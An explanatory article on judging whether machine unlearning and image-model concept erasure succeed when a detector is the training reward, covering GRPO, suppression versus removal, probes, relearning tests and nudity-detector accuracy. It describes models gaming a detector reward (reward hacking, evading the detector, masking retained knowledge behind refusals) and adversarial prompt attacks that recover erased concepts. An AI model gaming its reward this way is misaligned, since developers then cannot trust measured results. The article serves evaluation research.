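# Judging whether a concept has been erased when a detector supplies the training reward

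## What does it mean to train a model to forget with a detector as the reward?

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer has, or no longer shows, some target knowledge or ability. In a language model, the target might be a person's private details or the text of a copyrighted book. In an image generator, it might be nudity, garbage trucks or Van Gogh's style, and removing it is called concept erasure. Some recent methods use reinforcement learning. The model produces outputs, an automatic detector scores each one for the absence of the target, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. A model with a high score may have lost the target, but it may also still have it and not show it, or produce it in a form the detector misses. The score can be the same in each case.

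### Why developers edit a model instead of retraining it

The direct way to make a model forget something is to delete the relevant data and retrain from scratch. *Reinforcement Unlearning via Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Zaradoukas, Prenkaj and Kasneci, 2026) uses this to define perfect forgetting. An edit achieves exact unlearning if the resulting parameters have the same distribution as parameters trained on the remaining data alone. Retraining a large model is rarely practical. A frontier training run costs too much to repeat for every deletion request, and people who work on a deployed language model usually lack the original training corpus, so they cannot pick out what to delete.

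Retraining can also make the model worse. The developers of Stable Diffusion, an open image generator that much erasure research tests on, filtered sexual content out of the training data before training version 2.0. *RealEra* (2024) attributes high retraining costs and a loss of image quality to that choice.

Erasing a concept by reinforcement learning takes longer than editing it out, because the model has to generate images throughout training. The editing method in *Empty SPACE* (2026) erases a concept from Stable Diffusion 1.5 in under 15 seconds on one graphics card, and from a larger model in about a minute. The one in *VisualErase* (2026) took 14.2 minutes on a data-centre chip to erase Van Gogh's style. Each reinforcement learning run in *Critic-Guided Reinforcement Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion* (Vysotskyi, Kohut and colleagues, 2026) took two to five hours on one such chip,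 which is still far less computation than training an image generator from scratch.

### Pushing predictions and scoring outputs

Many image generators are diffusion models. They start from random noise and remove it over a few dozen steps. At each step a network predicts the noise to subtract, given the half-finished image and the prompt. The older erasure methods train that prediction directly. Kim and Qi (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, write the general objective as

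minimise ‖ Φ(z, c_erase) − Φ₀(z, c_target) ‖²

Here z is the half-finished image, Φ₀ is the frozen original network, and Φ is the copy being trained. The term c_erase encodes a prompt with the unwanted concept ("Van Gogh"), and c_target encodes a harmless replacement ("artist"). After training, Φ predicts roughly the same thing for "Van Gogh" as Φ₀ does for "artist".

*Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2023) introduced the standard method of this family. The method needs only a text description of the concept because its training data is the difference between the frozen model's predictions with and without the prompt, as *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words* (2025) explains. The rough counterpart for language models is gradient ascent, which raises the model's prediction error on the text it should forget.

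Reward methods score finished outputs instead. Vysotskyi and colleagues treat the denoising run as a series of decisions and reward only the final image. For nudity, their reward is r = 1 − p, where p is the probability of sexual content according to a public image classifier. The developer doesn't need a replacement concept or an example of a correct output, and can use any detector that returns a number, even a word list. However, the detector's output becomes the working definition of the target. If the detector flags a narrower range of images than the developer would call nudity, the model is trained to avoid only that narrower range.

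### One training step

A common algorithm for this is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced to train a language model on mathematics. In *Flow-GRPO*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) adapted it to image generators. GRPO compares varied outputs for the same prompt, but their models follow a fixed path from the starting noise to the image, so they had to add randomness to the generating process.

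A step begins with a prompt that is likely to bring out the target, say "a nude figure on a beach". The current model generates a group of outputs for it. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 per question, while *FlowErase-RL* (2026), an erasure method for image models, samples 8 images in each iteration. The detector then gives every output a reward r, for instance 1 if it finds no target and 0 if it finds one. From the rewards the algorithm computes each output's advantage, which measures how far the output stands above or below its own group:

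A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

Suppose two of eight images pass the detector. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. A passing image has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73. A failing image has (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. Implementations differ slightly. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) divides by one less than the group size when computing the standard deviation, which would give advantages of +1.62 and −0.54.

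The update changes the model's weights to make the two passing images more probable and the six failing ones less probable, each in proportion to its advantage. A clipping rule keeps any single update small. Every part of an output gets the same advantage. Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026) prove this for text in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, where filler words in a rewarded answer get as much credit as the words that mattered. The image versions likewise give every denoising step the same advantage. So the update carries no information about which feature of an image satisfied the detector.

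*Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) shows that with pass/fail rewards, a passing output's advantage simplifies to √(fails / passes). Training therefore reinforces a passing output more strongly when fewer outputs in its group pass, regardless of why it passed. In a group of eight, each passing output gets √3 ≈ 1.73 (the value above) if two pass, √7 ≈ 2.65 if only one passes, and 0.38 if seven pass.

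If all eight images fail or all eight pass, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from that prompt. Training on a pass/fail reward can therefore start only if the model already produces passing images sometimes. Learning stops once the detector passes every image, even if it has missed the target in some of them.

When rewards are graded rather than pass/fail, a classifier will rarely give eight plainly explicit images identical probabilities, and dividing by the standard deviation magnifies the small gaps. Seven images with a reward of 0.02 and one with 0.05 produce the same advantages as seven fails and one pass. The highest-scoring image gets an advantage of +2.65, even though all eight show what the developer wants removed.

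With nothing but the reward to guide it, the model could drift anywhere that scores well. GRPO therefore subtracts a KL penalty from the objective:

β × KL(new model ‖ reference model)

The reference is usually the original model. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is zero when two models give the same probabilities to every output and grows as those probabilities move apart. β sets the weight of the penalty (0.04 in *DeepSeekMath*). Liu and colleagues measured the penalty's effect on a task unrelated to forgetting, drawing the right objects in the right number and place. Accuracy, which was the reward, reached 0.95 both with and without the penalty, so it did not reveal the difference in image quality. On an automatic quality scale, the original model scored 4.07, the model trained with the penalty scored 4.01, and the one trained without it scored 2.77.

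This is a case of reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without achieving what the reward was meant to measure. *Flow-DPPO* (2026) likewise found that a moderate KL penalty reduced reward hacking early in the training of an image model. However, the recipe for mathematical reasoning in *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) leaves the penalty out to encourage exploration.

The KL penalty can work against unlearning because it keeps the model close to the original, which has the target. Zaradoukas and colleagues argue that ordinary abilities survive their training because the average of any score between 0 and 1 can change by at most √(KL/2), or 0.16 when the divergence is 0.05. The same limit applies to the frequency of the target, which is also between 0 and 1. On any set of prompts where the divergence stays that small, training can lower that frequency by at most 0.16.

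### What a high reward can mean

The developer wants removal, meaning that the model can no longer produce the target even when someone tries to bring it back. After removal, an image model given the prompt "a nude figure on a beach" paints a clothed bather, even if someone rewords the prompt or trains the model further on other pictures. A language model asked about the novelist Stephen King, one of Zaradoukas and colleagues' test cases, does no better than a model whose training data never mentioned King, however many hints the user gives.

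Suppression looks like erasure from the outside, because the model withholds the target on ordinary prompts, but the model can still produce it. An image model might paint bathers clothed, then paint them nude again after someone fine-tunes it on unrelated pictures. *Erased but Recoverable* (2026) tests for this by fine-tuning erased models on images of a dog unrelated to the erased concepts. In a language model, suppression is often refusal. For example, the model answers "I don't know" to a direct question about Stephen King, then supplies his name when a user asks it to finish a list of horror writers. Zaradoukas and colleagues warn that training a model to refuse can leave traces of the knowledge that re-emerge later.

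*SoK* (2025), a review of unlearning for language models, describes suppression as the more pragmatic aim because complete and irreversible erasure is so hard to guarantee. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) distinguishes removal methods, which target the influence of data on a model's parameters, from suppression methods, which target the model's outputs. It argues that treating the two as interchangeable misleads people about what unlearning can do for legal compliance.

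In evasion, the target remains in the output but the detector does not flag it. An image model might draw a nude as a loose charcoal sketch that a classifier trained on photographs labels safe. A language model might refer to Stephen King as "the horror writer from Maine" when the word list contains only his name and book titles. Zaradoukas and colleagues use a reward of 1 if no forbidden term appears and 0 otherwise, and they acknowledge that it does not directly capture paraphrases beyond the listed terms.

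Finally, the model may simply be broken. An image generator that answers every prompt with smears of colour produces no detectable nudity, and a language model that repeats one word forever never mentions King. Milder damage is more common. *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* (2025) reports that applying the standard prediction-pushing method to all of a model's parameters can significantly degrade the concepts developers meant to keep. Gradient ascent on text can make a language model collapse completely. Training with a detector reward can also damage a model. When *FlowErase-RL* was applied to an older Stable Diffusion model, detections of exposed body parts fell from 743 to 29, but FID, which measures distance from real photographs (lower is better), rose from 34.86 to 56.38.

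The reward cannot distinguish these outcomes because it is a single number computed from the model's outputs on the training prompts. It does not measure what the model could still generate under other conditions, and it counts any target image the detector misses as a pass. An average reward of 0.98 could mean that 2% of the images still show nudity and the detector catches all of them, or that 20% do and it catches one in ten (ignoring false alarms). The same problem occurs within each training step. If one of the two passing images in the worked example showed a bather in a swimsuit and the other a nude that the detector missed, both got +1.73.

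Extra reward terms help most with limiting damage. In *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning*, Han and Lee (2026) trained a small controller that steers a frozen image generator away from unsafe content. When they dropped the reward on the final image, which included terms for visual appeal and fit to the prompt, the share of inappropriate images on ordinary prompts barely changed (0.22 against 0.19), but FID worsened from 15.76 to 18.43. A quality term would help much less with suppression, since a model that withholds the target can still produce good pictures.

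### The training judge and the outside judge

The training judge is the detector whose output is used as the reward. An outside judge is a detector or a person that scores the finished model and played no part in the reward. Training amounts to a long search for outputs that the training judge passes, so a pass from that same judge is weak evidence that the target has gone. *DeepSeekMath* includes a partial remedy. It keeps retraining the reward model as the main model changes, on the grounds that an old one may no longer be adequate. A fixed word list or an off-the-shelf nudity classifier is not updated in this way.

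Han and Lee built their reward from two detectors. To "rule out circularity", they also scored the results with a third, Q16, which they had not used in training. *FlowErase-RL* also uses one nudity classifier for the reward and a different one to count exposed body parts afterwards.

An outside judge exposes evasion only where it detects what the training judge misses, so its usefulness depends on how different the two judges are. Two classifiers trained on similar photographs may well miss the same charcoal sketch. Even a perfect outside judge cannot detect suppression if it is given only outputs from ordinary prompts, because the target does not appear in them. Finding the target requires a recovery test, a deliberate attempt to bring it back through unusual prompts, repeated sampling, input images or further training.

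## What would count as having erased a concept?

Unlearning papers use "erased" for several different findings, and evidence for one often doesn't support another. The weakest is that a detector didn't find the concept in the model's outputs for a list of prompts. The strongest is that the edited model relearns the concept no faster than a model that was never trained on it.

### No detections

Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Erased or Dormant?*, write the weakest standard as

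p(x ∈ X_target | c) = 0 for every prompt c in C_target

Here p is the probability that the model's image x belongs to X_target, the set of images showing the concept, and C_target is a limited list of prompts. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) builds such a list in a typical way. The unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 generated five images per prompt, and a prompt was eligible only if a detector found the concept in all five. The test used 200 eligible prompts per concept.

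A test with no detections supports a claim only about the detector and prompts used, since other wordings remain untested. Even for those prompts, the claim is approximate. If 200 independent images give no detections, the true detection rate could still be as high as about 1.5% (at 95% confidence).

Language-model benchmarks that count wrong answers apply the same standard. In *Position*, Yoon, Jun and No (2026) include in this group WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, chemistry and hacking. They object that a lower score is not always better. A model that never saw the data would guess and sometimes be partly right, whereas a model that refuses everything has almost no word overlap with the correct answers.

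In a stricter test, the tester searches for prompts that bring the concept back. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues use two such searches in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (2025). Textual inversion optimises a new word embedding until the erased model draws the concept, and UnlearnDiffAtk looks for adversarial prompts. If both fail, the developer can say the model withstood these searches, though a better search might succeed.

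A successful search is also hard to interpret, because the prompt itself can supply the missing information. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* describes how a user can provide removed knowledge in the prompt, and the model then reasons as if it had never lost it. An optimised embedding might likewise carry part of the concept. To tell whether the model or the prompt supplied it, the tester needs to run the same search on a model that never learned the concept.

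### Matching a model that never saw the target

Yoon and colleagues would reserve the term "machine unlearning" for exact unlearning, meaning a match with a model retrained without the unwanted data, and for close approximations to it. The approximate version is

Dist(L(Θ′), L(Θ_R)) ≤ τ

Θ′ is the edited model and Θ_R is the retrained one. L is the distribution of models each procedure yields, since training is random. Dist is some measure of distance, in parameters or behaviour, and τ is the tolerance.

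The TOFU benchmark uses 200 fictitious authors, so researchers can fine-tune a reference model that has never read about some of them. TOFU compares how strongly the unlearned model and the reference model favour correct answers over incorrect ones. *Unlearning by Extrapolating a Shrink-and-Heal Lookahead* (2026) also scores methods by their distance from a retrained model. On a benchmark of news articles, the methods that pushed verbatim recall below the retrained model's level substantially damaged knowledge the model was supposed to keep. A standard that only counts detections would have rewarded these methods for the lower recall.

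If an unlearned model closely matches one retrained without the deleted data, that supports the claim that the data no longer influence the behaviour measured. Their influence can extend to abilities well beyond the deleted text. Yoon and colleagues imagine a model trained without permission on another model's mathematical reasoning. After unlearning, it refuses every question from that dataset, so it passes a test of refusals. It still fails the retraining standard because it is better at mathematics than it would have been without the data.

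An edited model can closely match a retrained one and still be able to produce the target. CommonCanvas is an image generator trained only on images with Creative Commons licences. Its training data contain no unlicensed copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse, but do include personal photographs from places like Disney World. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* shows that the model still draws a recognisable Mickey when asked. An edited model that matched CommonCanvas perfectly would meet the retraining standard but fail the weaker test of no detections.

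The standard also requires a list of the data to delete, and concepts rarely come with one. Someone removing Spiderman could delete the copyrighted images but keep photos of people in Halloween costumes, or delete everything to do with spiders, comic books, and red and blue. A request to "forget Stephen King" might cover his life, novels, quotations or film adaptations. Detector rewards are popular for such targets, so the reference model needed to judge erasure usually does not exist.

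### No readable trace inside the model

Each layer of a neural network converts its input into a list of numbers, called a representation. A researcher can freeze the network and train a small classifier, or probe, to detect the concept from a representation. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026) applied this test to image classifiers and found that unlearning methods mainly altered the final layer, leaving the forgotten classes detectable in earlier layers. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) similarly found that a language model can fail every multiple-choice question while a trained decoder still recovers the answers from its hidden layers.

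Research on linear concept erasure gives "no readable trace" an exact meaning, called guardedness. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, begin with a family V of predictors, such as all linear classifiers. They measure how much a representation X helps the best predictor in V to guess the concept Z:

I_V(X → Z) = H_V(Z) − H_V(Z | X)

H_V(Z) is the lowest average error (measured as log loss) that a predictor in V can reach while ignoring X. Such a predictor makes the same guess every time. If 5% of images show nudity, it gives every image a 5% chance of showing nudity. H_V(Z | X) is the lowest average error that a predictor in V can reach using X. The representation is guarded against V if the difference between the two is smaller than a chosen ε, so no predictor in V does noticeably better than the constant guess.

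*LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) proves that a representation is linearly guarded exactly when its average is the same for examples with the concept and examples without it. Linearly guarded means that no linear predictor of the concept can improve on a constant under any convex measure of error, including log loss and squared error. Equal averages guarantee this because a linear predictor's average output over a group equals its output at the group's average point, so its average output is the same for both groups.

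Their method, also called LEACE, makes the smallest edit that equalises the averages:

r(x) = x − W⁺ P W (x − E[X])

The formula first subtracts the overall average E[X]. W rescales the result so that it varies equally in every direction, P picks out the part correlated with the concept, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. LEACE then subtracts that part from x. Belrose and colleagues tested LEACE on short biographies encoded by the language model BERT. Linear classifiers could then predict a person's gender only at chance, while accuracy at predicting the person's profession fell from 79.3% to 77.3%.

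A small example shows what a nonlinear predictor can still find. Suppose a network represents each of four images by three numbers, a, b and c.

| Image | Shows nudity | a | b | c | c after LEACE | a × b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | yes | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | no | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| 4 | no | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |

Before erasure, a linear predictor can predict the answer from c. LEACE replaces c with its average, 0. The averages of a and b are already 0 in both groups, so the best linear predictor can now do no better than guessing 0.5 for every image, which gives a squared error of 0.25. A predictor that multiplies a by b still gets all four images right.

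Even a linear rule can still do better than a constant guess. The rule "nudity if a + b is greater than 1" sorts three of the four images correctly, while a constant guess gets two right. The theorem doesn't exclude this because it covers only convex measures of error, and the number of correct answers isn't one.

Ravfogel and colleagues use a similar four-cluster pattern to show that a four-way classifier, trained on guarded data, can recover the concept by identifying the cluster. Guarding against every predictor would require the representation and the concept to be statistically independent, and *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that linear guardedness does not imply independence. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that blocking a general nonlinear predictor without damaging the representation is intractable unless one knows in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, the representation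 could contain the concept information in encrypted form.

A concept is guarded against a family of predictors if even the best of them fails to predict it after being retrained on the edited data. Absence in this sense is always relative to the chosen family. The same idea applies to a model's outputs. A detector used as a training reward is an extreme case because it is usually a single fixed predictor, so passing it rules out far less than guardedness does.

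Taken literally, "no readable trace" is also too strict a standard. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) trained probes on networks that sort small photographs into ten classes. A probe identified images of the forgotten class 98.2% of the time in the original network and 45.1% of the time in a network retrained without that class, because features learned from other pictures help to recognise new ones. Several unlearned networks almost never gave the class as an output, yet probes identified it 70% to 83% of the time. The evidence that a trace remains is how far those figures exceed 45.1%. *Do Vision Models Truly Forget?* (2026) also uses a retrained model as the baseline for probe accuracy.

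A probe can find information that the model no longer uses, so a trace of the target does not prove that the target will come back. It is still a warning sign, since *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) found that language models with more residual knowledge in their representations were also easier to attack.

### No faster relearning

The most demanding standard concerns what happens when someone trains the model further. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes changes that contain the forgotten material from changes that do not. Training on unrelated data or rounding the weights to save memory should not bring the target back, because neither supplies the forgotten material. Training on the forgotten material will teach it to any model, so the test is whether the unlearned model learns it faster than a model that had never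 been trained on it.

Liu and Zhang treat a concept as not removed if a small change to the prompt or parameters makes it reappear. But DreamBooth, a fine-tuning method, can teach an image generator a new subject from a handful of pictures, so even a model that never knew the concept might produce it after a small change. Deciding how small a change has to be to count therefore requires comparing the erased model with one that never knew the concept.

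Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, test for erasure without that model. They fine-tune the unlearned model on some of the supposedly removed facts and test it on others that cannot be guessed from the first group. Any of these other facts that it recovers must still have been in the weights. With current unlearning methods, most of the lost accuracy returned.

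Passing a relearning test supports the claim that the model's weights give it no head start in relearning the concept under the training recipe tried. The model might relearn it faster with another recipe, but no practical test comes closer to showing that the concept has been removed.

### Avoiding a concept and losing it

Outputs alone may not show why an image model stopped drawing something. A diffusion model usually produces a coherent picture even from a nonsense string of letters. So if a model trained to erase the concept of a dog responds to the prompt "image of a dog" with a coherent picture that has no dog in it, the model may have lost the concept, or it may still have the concept but avoid drawing it.

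Lu and colleagues propose two mechanisms of erasure. In guidance-based avoidance, the edit stops the prompt "dog" from steering denoising towards dogs, but the model may still be able to generate one if it is guided in another way. In destruction-based removal, the prompt still steers denoising towards dogs, but the edit has lowered the model's underlying probability of producing one, so the model produces something similar that is still likely.

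Destruction should give similar replacements each time and do more damage to related concepts, while avoidance should give varied replacements. Lu and colleagues strengthened each edit gradually and tracked how the images changed. Gradient ascent tended to settle on one substitute, while the standard prediction-pushing method produced more varied images. Gradient ascent also did more damage to unrelated concepts, which a classifier recognised in 52.2% of its images, against 70.4% and 71.3% for two versions of the standard method.

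The paper describes the dichotomy as "not absolute", and some methods that resisted adversarial prompts failed when the model received part of an image to complete. The labels are inferred from behaviour, so they are better treated as hypotheses about a method than as settled conclusions. None of the methods tested used a detector's reward, and either mechanism would raise such a reward.

### What should appear instead

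A reward for the target concept's absence does not specify what the model should produce instead. Image erasure methods that specify a replacement usually use the same one for every concept. Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, found that choosing a replacement for each concept does less damage to unrelated concepts. How far the erasure should reach is also unsettled. Lu and colleagues ask whether removing Van Gogh's style should also remove Edvard Munch's.

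Language models have a wider range of possible responses. A model asked about the plot of a Stephen King novel could refuse, change the subject, or discuss horror fiction in general without mentioning anything specific to King. Balbastre, Orduña and Pérez (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reward Specification and Benchmark Reliability*, argue that the general answer is the useful one whenever it is possible, and that a model that refuses every related question has not learned to give it. The four rewards they compared led to markedly different kinds of answers.

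Under the retraining standard, by contrast, the right replacement is whatever the retrained model would say, even if it lacks the fact and confidently makes one up. Yoon and colleagues accept this as a consequence of removing information. A developer who wants an honest "I don't know" is asking for a policy about how the model answers, and should test for that directly.

### When suppression is enough

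Where people can reach a model only through a company's website, there is a good case for accepting suppression. The main risk is exposure, and the company can screen prompts and outputs as well as edit the model. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* argues that output suppression is often what the interested parties care about. It cites a 2019 ruling in which the EU's highest court required Google to keep certain links out of search results in member states, without necessarily deleting the underlying data. Demanding removal also risks damaging the model. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) found that existing methods tended either to leave the knowledge recoverable or to damage the model badly.

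Suppression is not enough when the obligation concerns the data themselves. *SoK* gives the example of data protection law, which may require strong guarantees of removal, whereas filtering harmful knowledge may not.

The case against suppression is strongest when a developer releases the weights, because anyone who downloads the model can run it without the company's filters and fine-tune it privately for as long as they like. A clean result on ordinary prompts is then weak evidence of safety, since users may modify the model. A relearning test is the better standard for such a release, and also for a hosted model that customers can fine-tune.

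## How accurate are the detectors that judge erased image models?

*Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) found that NudeNet, a detector used in many erasure papers, missed 27% to 50% of nude images, depending on the test set. It almost never flagged the paper's images without nudity. But when *VisualErase* ran NudeNet on an erased model under attack, NudeNet flagged 36 of 118 cases, and a stricter rule found no nudity in any of them. A published nudity rate can therefore be too low or too high.

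### From an image to a verdict

NudeNet lists the body parts it finds in an image, each with a location and a confidence score between 0 and 1. To decide whether the image contains nudity, researchers choose which parts count and how high the score must be. Liu and colleagues count six exposed parts: female breasts, male breasts, female genitalia, male genitalia, buttocks and the anus. The stricter rule in *VisualErase* leaves out male breasts.

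Thresholds vary even within a paper. *TEA* (Farashah, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses 0.6 for most of its tests and 0.45 for one set of adversarial prompts, to match earlier work. *VisualErase* uses 0.45 when it relies on NudeNet alone and 0.70 when NudeNet is one part of a larger rule.

Suppose NudeNet scores a man's bare chest at 0.65 and a woman's bare breast at 0.52 in the same beach picture. With the six-part list and a threshold of 0.45, both count as detections. At a threshold of 0.6, only the man's chest counts. If the list also excludes male chests, the picture has no detections and passes.

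Some papers report the share of images with at least one detection, while others count all the body parts detected. Farashah and colleagues count body parts in images generated from I2P, a set of 4,703 user-written prompts. The detector found 8 in their erased model's images, less than 1% of the original model's count, so the original Stable Diffusion 1.4 must have had more than 800. *FlowErase-RL* reports 743 for an older Stable Diffusion model before erasure. These totals are comparable only if the papers used the same detection threshold, list of body parts, prompts and random seeds.

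Q16 is built on CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. It labels a whole image as safe or harmful, and its harmful label covers violence as well as sexual content. The label doesn't identify the type of harm, so it can't be used to distinguish nudity from violence.

LlavaGuard is a vision-language model (a language model that also accepts images) built for screening pictures. *VisualErase* puts two yes/no questions to it: whether sexual anatomy is recognisable, and whether the picture as a whole is a nude. For each question, the evaluators subtract the model's score for "No" from its score for "Yes". An image counts as nude only if

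- the anatomy margin is at least 1.0,
- the composition margin is at least about 1.64, and
- either the anatomy margin reaches 2.5 or NudeNet finds a relevant part with a score of at least 0.70.

Requiring all three conditions reduces false alarms, but it also creates more ways to miss a nude, because an image that doesn't meet all three isn't flagged.

General vision-language models can give finer labels. Kil, Nam and colleagues (2026), in *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, used Qwen3-VL-8B to label each image as safe, partial, full or not relevant. For nudity, "not relevant" means the image contains no human figure. The model's labels agreed with those of 20 people on 82.6% of images overall, 93.0% for sexual content and 70.0% for harassment. The figure for sexual content comes from only 43 images, so the true agreement could plausibly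 be between 81% and 98%. These agreement rates also don't distinguish missed content from false alarms.

The "not relevant" label is useful because, according to Kil and colleagues, NudeNet and Q16 often classify images that have collapsed into noise as safe. On one set of adversarial prompts, they found that the erasure method RECE produced no full nudity, but 45.6% of its images were not relevant. A yes/no nudity detector would probably have recorded that result as a complete success.

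### How many nude images they miss

Liu and colleagues tested the detectors on three sources of images: the dataset that NudeNet's developers used to train and test it, photographs from the web collection LAION, and pictures generated by Stable Diffusion. They published each detector's accuracy and sensitivity. Every test set had equal numbers of images with and without nudity, so accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, where specificity means the share of images without the target that the detector passes. That makes it possible to work out the specificity:

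specificity = 2 × accuracy − sensitivity

| Detector | Test images | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | NudeNet's dataset | 49.9% | 99.5% |
| NudeNet | LAION | 51.1% | 99.3% |
| NudeNet | Generated | 56.9% | 99.8% |
| Q16 | NudeNet's dataset | 38.7% | 82.8% |
| Q16 | LAION | 23.3% | 96.7% |
| Q16 | Generated | 5.8% | 99.2% |

NudeNet misses about half the nude images even in the dataset its developers used. It did slightly better on generated images, and that result could be an underestimate because the labels seem to be based on the prompts. If Stable Diffusion sometimes drew a clothed person when the prompt asked for a nude one, NudeNet would have been right not to flag the image, but the test would have counted it as a miss.

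A second test avoids most of this problem. Liu and colleagues hand-picked 300 easily recognisable nude images from each source and checked NudeNet's output themselves. NudeNet found at least one exposed body part in 68% of the images from its own dataset, 58% of those from LAION and 73% of the generated ones. They call these figures "overall accuracy", but the test included only nude images, so the figures are sensitivities. NudeNet therefore missed between 27% and 42% of the images, depending on the source.

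In the same test, NudeNet had a missed detection rate of 21% on its own dataset. The test checked 300 images for six body parts each, and about 379 of those 1,800 checks were misses, so the rate is a share of checks, not of nude images. Many of the checks were for parts that weren't visible, which NudeNet can't miss, so it must have missed more than 21% of the visible parts.

Q16 is much worse, and catches about one in seventeen of the generated nudes. This weakens Han and Lee's use of Q16 as an outside judge. If Q16 misses nudity in their images as often as it did in these, its results add almost no evidence that nudity is gone, though it may still be useful for detecting other kinds of harm.

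Detectors for other concepts also miss some images. In the same study, ResNet-50, a standard object classifier, missed 24% of the generated churches and 30% of the generated parachutes but raised almost no false alarms.

A detector's misses can also affect methods that don't use it as a reward. Kim, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency-Preserving Concept Erasure via Unsafe-Safe Pairing and Directional Fisher-Weighted Adaptation*, train on pairs of nude and clothed images. They keep a generated picture as an example of nudity only if the ImageGuard classifier detects nudity in it, so any kind of nude that ImageGuard misses is left out of the training set.

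Liu and colleagues trained a more sensitive classifier on images from all three sources. It caught 99.0% of the generated nudes, with a specificity of 99.3%. On images from NudeNet's dataset, it caught 99.2% of the nudes, but its specificity was 86.5%, so it wrongly flagged more than one in eight pictures without nudity. The test images came from the same sources as the training images, so the classifier could be less accurate on an erased model's output.

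### False alarms on erased models

The results in *VisualErase* suggest that false alarms can matter even when a detector's specificity is above 99%. When the evaluators attacked their erased model with UnlearnDiffAtk, NudeNet at a threshold of 0.45 flagged 36 of 118 cases (30.5%), while the LlavaGuard rule flagged none. Each case includes the image from the ordinary prompt as well as the attack's output, so NudeNet had more than one chance to raise a false alarm.

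The published examples include men's torsos, covered people, armour, puppets, unrelated objects and abstract textures that resemble skin. Some contain a blurred patch like one a censor would add. Such images are probably rare in Liu and colleagues' test sets, where the comparison pictures came from ordinary prompts such as "a girl playing by the lake". An erased model under attack produces far more borderline and damaged images, so the detector's false-alarm rate can be higher on its output.

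Detectors also produce false positives for concepts other than nudity. *VisualErase* erased the singer Taylor Swift from a model, and a celebrity detector flagged eight images across three attacks as successful recoveries. The evaluators checked all eight and recognised Swift in none of them. For the tench, a freshwater fish, they abandoned detailed numbers because the classifier often labelled fishing scenes, blurred objects and other fish as tench.

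### A better judge or a laxer standard?

When a new judge reports less nudity than NudeNet, it may be making fewer mistakes or using a narrower definition of nudity. Results for unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.4 show how large the differences between judges can be. Ring-A-Bell and MMA are published sets of adversarial prompts.

| Judge | Paper | Flagged on Ring-A-Bell | Flagged on MMA |
|---|---|---|---|
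| NudeNet at 0.6 (0.45 for MMA) | Farashah and colleagues | 98.1% | 93.2% |
| NudeNet at 0.45 | *VisualErase* | 96.8% | 70.9% |
| LlavaGuard rule | *VisualErase* | 70.5% | 34.8% |
| Qwen3-VL, "full" label only | Kil and colleagues | 50.6% | 63.8% |

Only the two middle rows give scores for the same images, since prompt subsets and random seeds can differ between papers. Two papers used NudeNet at a threshold of 0.45 on the same model and the same type of attack, but got 93.2% and 70.9%. The gap could come from different lists of body parts, different prompts or different versions of NudeNet, so reporting the threshold is not enough to make results comparable.

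On 118 ordinary nudity prompts, NudeNet flagged 94.1% of the unmodified model's images and the LlavaGuard rule flagged 35.6%, a difference of 69 images. Most of these are probably not simple mistakes by NudeNet, because it rarely flagged clothed people in Stable Diffusion's ordinary output. The LlavaGuard rule missed 4 of 19 nudes among the labelled images used to tune it, but correcting for misses at that rate would raise its count only from 42 to about 53. Much of the remaining gap probably consists of images that are nude by NudeNet's standard but acceptable by the rule's.

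The narrower standard is reasonable for some purposes, since few people would want a puppet or a shirtless man to count as a failure of nudity erasure. But it also counts images as successes when a mosaic or strong blur hides the anatomy, and the *VisualErase* model sometimes produces that kind of blur instead of clothing. A developer who wants the model to draw a clothed person would count those images as failures, even though no nudity is recognisable.

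Kil and colleagues similarly count partial violations along with safe images in their main safety score. A score of 97% means that 97% of images had relevant content and no full violation, but some of those images may still contain nudity.

The choice of judge can also change which method looks best. Under the UnlearnDiffAtk attack, NudeNet flagged *VisualErase* in 30.5% of cases, compared with 13.4% for SalUn, 23.2% for AdvUnlearn and 25.4% for STEREO. Under the LlavaGuard rule, all four fell below 1%, and *VisualErase* moved from last place to a tie for first. The same team designed both *VisualErase* and the rule. The ranking is rough, because the percentages imply that some of the methods were tested on different numbers of prompts.

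Another result in the paper holds under both judges. TINA+, an attack that uses no text prompt, brought back nudity in 19.5% of cases for *VisualErase* and at least 73.7% for every other method, as measured by NudeNet. Under the LlavaGuard rule, the rates were 0% and at least 39.0%. The rates differ, but a large advantage for *VisualErase* under both judges is much better evidence than a ranking that holds under only one.

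### Correcting a reported rate

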